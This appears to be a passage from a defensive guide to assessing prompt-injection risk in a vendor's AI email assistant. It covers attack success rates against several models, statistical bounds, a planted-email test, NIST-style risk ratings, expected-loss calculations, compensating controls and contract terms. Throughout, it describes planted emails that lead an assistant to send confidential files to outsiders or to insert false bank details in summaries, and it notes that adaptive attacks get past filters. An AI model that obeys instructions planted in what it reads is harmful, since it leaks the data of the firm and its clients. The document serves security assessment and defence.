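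Attacks that work against a strong model often work against weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked against the weakest models rarely worked against the strongest. A vendor gains little protection by hiding which model it uses, because an attacker can develop a message against a resistant model and send it to customers of any product.

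Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, because real attackers know less about the conversation and the available tools. This is reasonable, but the rates are averages across many inexperienced participants and a small number of skilled ones who had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker would presumably exceed the average, as GPT-Red did in OpenAI's copy of the scenarios. The rates are a rough guide to what a mixed group of attackers achieves, but they don't predict how many firms will suffer an attack.

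### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one e-mail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chance of success for the next. Published results suggest that this is often untrue. The table compares what the formula predicts from the reported single-attempt rate with what the developer measured. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

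| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the chance of success every time, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that in one situation out of ten, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and that in the other nine no attempt can succeed. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts a 63% chance of success over 100 attempts. But the attacker would almost certainly succeed in the one weak situation and never in the others, so the true figure is about 10%.

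Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. In Gray Swan's competition, successes mostly rose in proportion to attempts, but against several models they came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had discovered an effective method and reused it. The formula therefore gives a cautious estimate for an attacker who keeps sending similar e-mails, but the estimate can be too low for one who learns.

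### When a test finds no successes

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero, and a simple rule can be used to estimate how high it could be.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for small rates is close to

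3/*n*.

If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 3/129, or about 2.3%. The result is impressive, but it is still consistent with one scenario in 43 being open to attack. With its added instruction, Beam had no failures in 560 attempts on a second test, which gives a bound of about 0.5%.

The bound covers only the attacks in the test, and Beam's test used a single fixed message.

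### A test of the firm's assistant

Suppose the vendor agrees in writing to let the firm test the assistant. The firm hires a security tester, who works in a trial account filled with invented files. The tester turns off the rule that blocks outside recipients, because otherwise the test would measure only that rule. The tester then sends 200 different planted e-mails among ordinary ones. An attempt counts as a success if a file arrives at an outside address that the tester controls.

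Six attempts succeed, which gives a rate of 3%. The assessor also needs an interval, because another 200 e-mails of the same kind might produce four successes or nine. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small proportions, is

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *r* is the measured rate and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *r* = 0.03 and *n* = 200, it runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

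The calculation treats the 200 attempts as independent. If the tester had written only ten e-mails and sent each one 20 times, all six successes might have come from the same e-mail, and the interval would be too narrow. Some repetition is still useful, because the same text can work once and fail the next time.

The interval covers only chance variation, not the possibility of a better attacker. The tester used known techniques and did not revise them after each failure, so the assessor uses judgement to raise the estimate from 3% to 5% and widen the range to between 1% and 20%. The lower end allows for real attackers who know less about the assistant than the tester did, or whose messages the firm's spam filter removes. The upper end, nearly seven times the measured rate, allows for attackers who adapt.

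20% is a reasonable limit for criminals who send similar messages to many companies, but Nasr and colleagues measured much larger increases. Someone who targeted the firm and spent weeks practising on a trial account might do better, and the assessor should note this. The assessor should also record the 3% and the 5% separately, so that a reader can see which number comes from the test and which from judgement.

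A wide range matters more if the attacker can repeat the attempt. If each planted e-mail has a 5% chance of success, the formula gives a 40% chance that at least one of ten succeeds. That chance is about 10% if the rate is 1%, and 89% if it is 20%.

### When no test is possible

The vendor may refuse permission for a test, or the firm may not be able to pay for one. The assessor can then borrow a range from comparable products and widen it to allow for the differences:

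1. Collect rates per attempt for indirect attacks on agents that read messages or use tools. Leave out results for direct attacks and rates that count 15 or more attempts together.
2. If the vendor has named its model, give most weight to results for that model. Use the figures without safeguards unless the vendor can show that it has similar ones.
3. Take the lowest and highest of the remaining rates as the starting range.
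4. Widen the range for anything unknown about the product, such as its filters, and for attackers who adapt.

Suppose the firm's vendor refuses a test and won't name its model. The assessor starts with the competition's range of 0.5% to 8.5%. She keeps the lower end at 0.5% because nothing suggests that the assistant resists attacks better than the best of 13 models. She raises the upper end to 30%, close to the rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent without safeguards, because the vendor may have no working safeguards either.

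For a range this wide, the middle value should be as many times larger than the lower end as it is smaller than the upper end, which makes it the square root of 0.5 × 30, or about 4%. With a test, the assessor reached a similar estimate of 5% but a narrower range, with an upper end 20 times the lower end instead of 60 times.

Before paying for a test or pressing the vendor to allow one, the assessor should check whether the decision depends on the result. If the firm would refuse to let the assistant send files to strangers even if only 0.5% of attacks succeeded, it doesn't need a more precise estimate. If it would accept a success rate of 0.5% but not 30%, it should insist on a test or limit what the assistant can do.

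## Rating the risk, limiting it and writing the finding

The firm's assessor now has an estimate of how often a planted e-mail would work, so she can rate the risk that one makes the assistant send confidential files to a stranger. She rates that risk for two versions of the product. In the version the vendor supplies, the assistant sends e-mail automatically. In the other, the vendor's recipient rule is turned on, so the assistant can write only to the firm's own addresses and an employee has to send any e-mail that goes outside the firm.

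Both ratings use the same illustrative inputs:

- Outsiders send the firm 20 planted e-mails a year.
- The assistant follows the instruction in 5% of them, the estimate based on the firm's test.
- If it does, there is a 30% chance that the firm suffers a loss. Many files would be useless to a thief, and the firm might notice in time.
- A loss costs $200,000 on average.

With the recipient rule on, the assistant still follows 5% of the instructions, but the chance of a loss falls from 30% to 3%. Some risk remains because an employee might send a draft without noticing a confidential attachment, or the assistant might leak data through a link or image.

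Only the 5% figure is based on a test. The other inputs are guesses that show how the method works, and a real firm would need its own.

### Rating the risk in words

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) rates risk on five levels, from very low to very high. The assessor judges how likely someone is to attempt the attack, how likely an attempt is to cause harm, and how serious the harm would be, then combines these judgements using two tables in the guide.

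NIST tells assessors to consider attackers' capability, their intent and how they choose targets when rating the likelihood of an attempt. Writing a planted e-mail takes little skill, and at 20 attempts a year, at least one is almost certain. NIST rates that likelihood "very high".

The chance of at least one loss from a year's attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.30)^20, or about 26%. The assessor calls that "somewhat likely", NIST's wording for moderate. With the rule on, the chance is about 3%, which she calls "highly unlikely", or very low.

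A loss of $200,000 would hurt a firm of 400 but wouldn't stop it from operating. That fits NIST's definition of moderate impact, which includes "significant financial loss". The impact would be high if the firm suffered a major financial loss or couldn't perform one of its main functions.

| | Rule off | Rule on |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an attempt | Very high | Very high |
| Likelihood that the attempts do harm | Moderate | Very low |
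| Overall likelihood (from NIST's table) | High | Low |
| Impact | Moderate | Moderate |
| Risk (from NIST's table) | Moderate | Low |

The firm has no data on the number of attempts, but the rating doesn't depend much on it. If the assessor rated the likelihood of an attempt as only "moderate", the risk would still be moderate with the rule off and low with it on.

The result depends more on how she defines the event. If she rated a single e-mail instead of a year's worth, the chance of harm would be 5% × 30%, or 1.5%. She would enter "very low", and the risk would be low even with the rule off. The firm's register covers a year, so a year's planted e-mails are the better unit.

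A borderline choice can also hide the effect of a safeguard. If the assessor called the 3% chance "unlikely" instead of "highly unlikely", the overall likelihood and the risk would both be moderate. The rating would then stay the same even though the rule made a loss about nine times less likely. NIST warns that such ratings can be very coarse and that a borderline case has to go into one level or the other. The assessor should therefore note any borderline choice beside the rating.

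### Rating the risk in money

The expected loss per year is

attempts per year × success rate × chance that a success causes a loss × size of the loss.

This gives 20 × 0.05 × 0.30 × $200,000 = $60,000 with the rule off and 20 × 0.05 × 0.03 × $200,000 = $6,000 with it on.

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to including security in a company's wider risk management, calls the cost of one event the single loss expectancy and the yearly figure the annualized loss expectancy. Managers should see both, because the yearly figure of $60,000 is an average. In about three years out of four the firm would lose nothing, and in the others it would usually lose about $200,000.

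The loss estimate should include indirect costs. NIST separates the primary impact, such as investigation costs and customer compensation, from secondary effects, which may be larger, such as lost contracts and fines. The firm might reach $200,000 by adding $60,000 for investigators and lawyers, $40,000 for compensating clients and $100,000 for contracts that clients don't renew.

The firm calls the $60,000 its inherent risk because the figure leaves out the effect of the firm's own safeguards. Strictly, the figure already accounts for some protection, since the 5% reflects whatever resistance the vendor and the model's developer have built in.

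### Which input decides the outcome

Suppose the firm's managers will tolerate an expected loss of up to $25,000 a year for any one entry in the register. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their main values.

| Input | Main value | Range | Expected loss, rule off | Expected loss, rule on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 2 to 200 | $6,000 to $600,000 | $600 to $60,000 |
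| Success rate | 5% | 1% to 20% | $12,000 to $240,000 | $1,200 to $24,000 |
| Chance that a success causes a loss | 30% off, 3% on | 10% to 60% off, 1% to 10% on | $20,000 to $120,000 | $2,000 to $20,000 |
| Size of the loss | $200,000 | $50,000 to $1,000,000 | $15,000 to $300,000 | $1,500 to $30,000 |

The number of attempts has the largest effect because the firm knows least about it, and more work on the success rate would not remove that uncertainty. The assessor can instead calculate how many attempts a year it would take to exceed the tolerance, which is nine with the rule off and 84 with it on. Nobody at the firm can promise that it will receive fewer than nine planted e-mails a year, so the managers have no good basis for accepting the assistant as supplied. They can more reasonably expect fewer than 84, and the logs will help show whether they are right.

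Whether the firm can use the product therefore depends on the recipient rule. The rule cuts the expected loss by a factor of ten regardless of the number of attempts, which is the least certain input, so the case for turning it on doesn't depend on that estimate.

Without the test, the assessor's range for the success rate would be 0.5% to 30%, and the expected loss with the rule on could reach $36,000. The test lowers that upper figure to $24,000, which is just within the tolerance.

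Changing all the inputs at once is less useful. With the rule off, the estimated loss ranges from $100 a year with all the lowest values to $24 million with all the highest. To reach the highest figure, the firm would have to lose $1 million 24 times in a year without turning the assistant off.

### A harm that the recipient rule doesn't prevent

A planted e-mail could also make the assistant put a false bank account number in a summary, and an employee might then pay a criminal. This harm needs its own entry. If attackers send 20 such e-mails a year, 5% of them succeed, staff act on 10% of the false numbers, and the average payment is $80,000, the expected loss is $8,000 a year.

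The recipient rule doesn't change this figure because nothing has to leave the firm by e-mail. So once the rule is on, false payments would cost more on average than stolen files. But if staff call the supplier on a number they already have before paying into a new account, the 10% might fall to 1% and the expected loss to $800.

### What each compensating control changes

A compensating control is a safeguard that the customer adds because the product doesn't supply it. NIST requires such a control to give protection equivalent or comparable to that of the control it replaces. A policy telling staff to "use the assistant with care" wouldn't meet that standard.

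| Control | What the firm would do | Input that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | Let the assistant open only current project folders | Size of the loss, and the chance that a stolen file is worth anything |
| Separation of outsiders' text from private data | Prevent the assistant from searching shared files while it handles a stranger's e-mail | Chance that a success causes a loss |
| Approval before sending | Have an employee check each message to an outside address | Chance that a success causes a loss |
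| Limits on outbound channels | Block outside recipients and turn off links and images in answers | Chance that a success causes a loss |
| Logging | Record what the assistant read, which tools it used and what it sent | Size of the loss, and knowledge of the number of attempts |
| Filtering | Scan incoming e-mail for planted instructions | Success rate |

Logging can shorten an attack and so reduce the loss, though it doesn't stop the first theft. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal the attack early. He suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Those logs would contain confidential e-mail, so the firm would have to protect them as carefully as the mailboxes.

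An assessor should be careful about multiplying the effects of several controls. If a filter and employee approval each stop nine attacks in ten, one in a hundred gets past both only if the controls fail independently. An e-mail polished enough to get past the filter may also produce a draft that looks normal to the employee.

### Why controls outside the model count for more than filters

The recipient rule is more reliable than a filter because it would still hold if attackers adapted their e-mails. A filter that stops nine planted e-mails in ten lowers the success rate from 5% to 0.5% and the expected loss to $6,000, the same as with the rule. But in tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past most of the filters more than 90% of the time. If attackers learned to get 90% of their e-mails past the firm's filter, the success rate would rise to 4.5% and the expected loss to $54,000.

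David C therefore advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't use a language model. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. OWASP likewise tells designers to assume that some injections will get past the model's training and the filters, and to limit the damage in advance. It wants the surrounding software to enforce access rules, rather than instructions in the prompt.

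David C cites two 2025 papers on designs that follow this principle. He describes the first, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH, as one of the first major publications on the subject. The second, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, sets out designs for different situations. He also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

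For the firm, the rule means that an assistant reading a stranger's e-mail should be able to do only what the stranger could do. It could summarise the message but couldn't open the shared files. The firm could build this with two models. The first reads the e-mail and has no tools. The second can use tools but never sees the e-mail's text, and ordinary software passes it only fixed items, such as a date or a choice from a list. A planted instruction could still distort the summary, but it couldn't reach the model that opens files.

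The firm can't rebuild the vendor's product in this way, but it may be able to get part of the benefit by setting up two assistants, one that handles outside mail and has no access to shared files, and one for internal work. Employees would then have to look up past correspondence themselves when they reply to a client, which removes some of the reason for buying the product.

### What approval prompts fail to catch

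The 3% in the calculation depends on employees reading what they send. If they missed a third of the dangerous messages, the chance of a loss would be 10% and the expected loss $20,000.

Evidence from coding and file-handling agents suggests that inattention is common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involve both problems. The reports show ways that approval fails, but they can't show how often it fails because they aren't a random sample of use.

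Approval prompts often show a command instead of its effect. A user who approves a short command to run a script also approves everything in the script. In the firm's case, a button marked "Send reply to Anna?" would have the same fault if it didn't show the full address and the attachments.

*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception delivered through an AI agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy. The firm might show a warning screen only when a message has an attachment or a new recipient, and let the user open the attachment from that screen with one click.

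Fewer prompts can also help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that it cut prompts in Claude Code by 84% by approving actions automatically inside a sandbox. This method's safety depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. The recipient rule also reduces prompts, since employees need to check only messages that leave the firm.

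Even a careful employee can miss an attack made up of several harmless-looking steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, an employee might approve copying a contract into a folder called "For review" and, an hour later, approve sending a supplier a link to that folder. Each request looks routine, but together they give the supplier the contract. Software that bars outside access to the folder would prevent this without relying on anyone to remember the earlier approval.

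### Accepting, restricting, requiring terms or refusing

NIST has the assessor compare the risk with the organisation's tolerance. Managers may accept a risk that is within the tolerance. Otherwise, they can reduce it or transfer part of it, for instance through insurance. If they can't bring it within the tolerance at a reasonable cost, they have to avoid it.

| Choice | When it is appropriate | Example |
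|---|---|---|
| Accept the product as supplied | The risk is already within the tolerance, and someone with the authority to bear the loss signs | The staff handbook chatbot |
| Restrict features | A control that the firm can check brings the risk within the tolerance, and the product is still worth buying | The e-mail assistant with the recipient rule on |
| Require terms from the vendor | The risk depends on something that only the vendor can do or know | Notice before the vendor changes the model |
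| Refuse | No affordable control is enough, the vendor withholds something the decision depends on, or a single loss would be intolerable | An assistant that needs automatic access to outside recipients and confidential files |

The firm can combine these choices. In this case, the assessor recommends that it buy the assistant, keep the recipient rule on and ask for notice of changes. A bank might reach the same decision but would also have to explain it to its banking supervisor.

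Insurance would pay some of the firm's costs but wouldn't recover a client's files or restore the client's trust. Before relying on insurance, the firm should ask whether the policy covers losses from a message that the firm's own software sent with valid permissions.

An average loss is a poor guide when a single event would be unbearable. Suppose a charity that shelters people from violent partners wants the same assistant, and its files contain its residents' addresses. A leak could lead to a death, which NIST's 2012 guide rates as a high impact. With the rule on, the overall likelihood is low, and the guide's table rates a low likelihood and a high impact as a low risk. The charity should still refuse to give the assistant access to those files. David C's advice that some systems may not be a good use for a language model applies here.

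Managers can guard against this by setting some tolerances as prohibitions instead of amounts. In NIST's example, a university accepts the loss of some student laptops but not of any sensitive data, so it doesn't allow such data on the laptops. The charity could likewise bar the assistant from its address files and use it only for fundraising mail.

NIST also allows staff to ask senior managers to reconsider the tolerance when a risk exceeds it. That is legitimate if the managers know what they are agreeing to. The register should show the old tolerance, the new one and the reason for the change, or a later reader might think the product had met the original tolerance.

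### Contract terms

A contract can require the safeguards that only the vendor can provide, as OWASP advises. For the e-mail assistant, the assessor might ask the firm's lawyer to draft terms that require the vendor to:

- give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, the assistant's tools or a security setting;
- leave any new way of sending data off until the firm turns it on;
- keep enforcing the recipient rule in ordinary software;
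- permit the firm to test with planted e-mails, and supply its own test results for each major version;
- report successful attacks promptly, along with any fix that leaves the customer something to check;
- provide logs that link each action to the e-mail or file behind it, and keep them for a year;
- let the firm end the contract with a refund if a change takes the risk above its tolerance.

The firm could also ask for compensation if a planted e-mail causes a loss, though even a vendor with good safeguards may refuse.

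A firm of 400 may have little power to change a standard contract. If it can get only one term, notice of changes is probably the most valuable. The assessor's test, the trial of the recipient rule and the rating all apply to the current version, so the firm needs to know when the vendor replaces it. A contract term doesn't reduce the expected loss by itself, so the assessor should lower the rating only after checking that the vendor has done what it promised.

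### When to reopen the assessment

NIST recommends deciding in advance which risk factors to monitor and what should trigger an update. If only one factor changes, the assessor can revisit that factor without repeating the whole assessment. For the e-mail assistant, the triggers would include:

- **The vendor changes the model, its instructions or its tools.** The 5% may no longer hold.
- **Someone at the firm turns off the recipient rule or connects another source of data.** The chance or size of a loss changes immediately.
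- **The logs show planted e-mails.** The firm can begin to replace its guess of 20 a year. A count of zero would be weaker evidence, since the logs may miss some.
- **Researchers publish an attack on this product or a similar one.** The assessor should check whether it avoids the recipient rule.
- **The vendor answers an open question or documents the attack.** The entry should then record the new evidence, even if the rating stays the same.
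- **A year passes.** A fixed date catches changes that nobody reported.

### A model register entry

NIST recommends describing a risk as a cause and its effect, and including the asset, the threat, the weakness and the consequence. "Prompt injection" alone does not give enough information. The register needs only a brief summary, and the firm can keep the details below in a linked record.

| Field | Entry |
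|---|---|
| Risk | An outsider sends an e-mail with hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and sends confidential files out under an employee's name. The firm pays for an investigation and loses clients. |
| Relevance | Anticipated. Researchers and Microsoft have documented a similar attack on another product. |
| What the vendor states | Its model provider has strong defences against prompt injection. Administrators can limit outgoing mail to the firm's own addresses (off by default). An engineer confirmed in writing that ordinary software enforces this limit. |
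| What the vendor does not address | None found: any mention of the attack in the manual for version 4.2 or on the trust page. We searched both in October 2026 for "prompt injection", "cross-prompt injection", "untrusted content" and "malicious instructions". The vendor has not answered two requests for its own test results. |
| What public evidence shows | EchoLeak (2025) showed that an outsider's e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The NCSC warns that the attack may never have a complete fix. Neither source concerns this product. |
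| What the firm tested | With the recipient rule off, 6 of 200 planted e-mails made version 4.2 send out a file. With the rule on, the assistant could not send a harmless file to a private address. |
| What the assessor assumes | 20 attempts a year (no data). A 5% success rate, range 1% to 20%, to allow for better attackers. A 30% chance that a success causes a loss, or 3% with the rule on. A loss of $200,000. |
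| Inherent risk | Moderate, about $60,000 a year |
| Treatment | Keep the recipient rule on. Turn off links and images in answers. Review the logs monthly. |
| Residual risk | Low, about $6,000 a year. It would exceed the $25,000 tolerance at 84 or more attempts a year. |
| Decision and owner | The operations director accepts the residual risk while the rule stays on. |
| Review | October 2027, or earlier if a listed trigger occurs |
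| Related entry | False bank details in summaries. The recipient rule does not reduce this risk. |

Separating the evidence this way lets a reader challenge one part without discarding the rest. If the vendor later sends a good test report, the assessor can revise the success rate and leave the number of attempts alone. If the operations director thinks 20 attempts a year is too low, she can see that it is an assumption and change it.

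### Common errors

**No entry at all.** The register has rows for the vendor's encryption, data retention and possible bankruptcy, but none for planted e-mails. This can happen when the assessor works from a checklist for conventional software, a habit that Kressel and colleagues warn about. The omission is hard to notice when reading the register, but a manager can find it by listing every product that gives outsiders' text to a language model and checking that each has a row for this risk.

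**"Not applicable" without a reason.** NIST accepts "not applicable" only when the attack can't reach the product or when detailed information about attackers indicates that none is expected to try it. A small firm will rarely have that information. NIST's template also leaves the remaining columns blank for a threat that isn't relevant, so nobody estimates the likelihood or the loss, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

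The assessor has mistaken the vendor's silence for safety if the entry reads "no known issues", or if it gives a residual rating lower than the inherent rating without naming a safeguard. A reviewer can check by asking which control accounts for each reduction. If the only answer is that the vendor has reported no problem, the two ratings should be the same.

**Silence recorded as a proven flaw.** The entry states that "the product is vulnerable to prompt injection and has no defences", but cites only a manual that doesn't mention the subject. The firm might reject a product with good safeguards, and if the vendor disproves the claim, managers will have reason to doubt the rest of the register. A more accurate entry would read: "The vendor's documents describe no safeguard against this attack. We have assumed there is none." The rating could be the same, but the vendor would know what evidence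 could change it.

**The assessor credits a model's test result to the product.** The success rate comes from a system card, and the entry names a model but no product version. Suppose the vendor built the assistant on Claude Opus 5, and the assessor used the 0.2% success rate per attempt reported for that model in Gray Swan's benchmark. The expected loss with the recipient rule off would come out at $2,400 a year instead of $60,000. That is well within the firm's tolerance, so the managers would probably have left the rule off.
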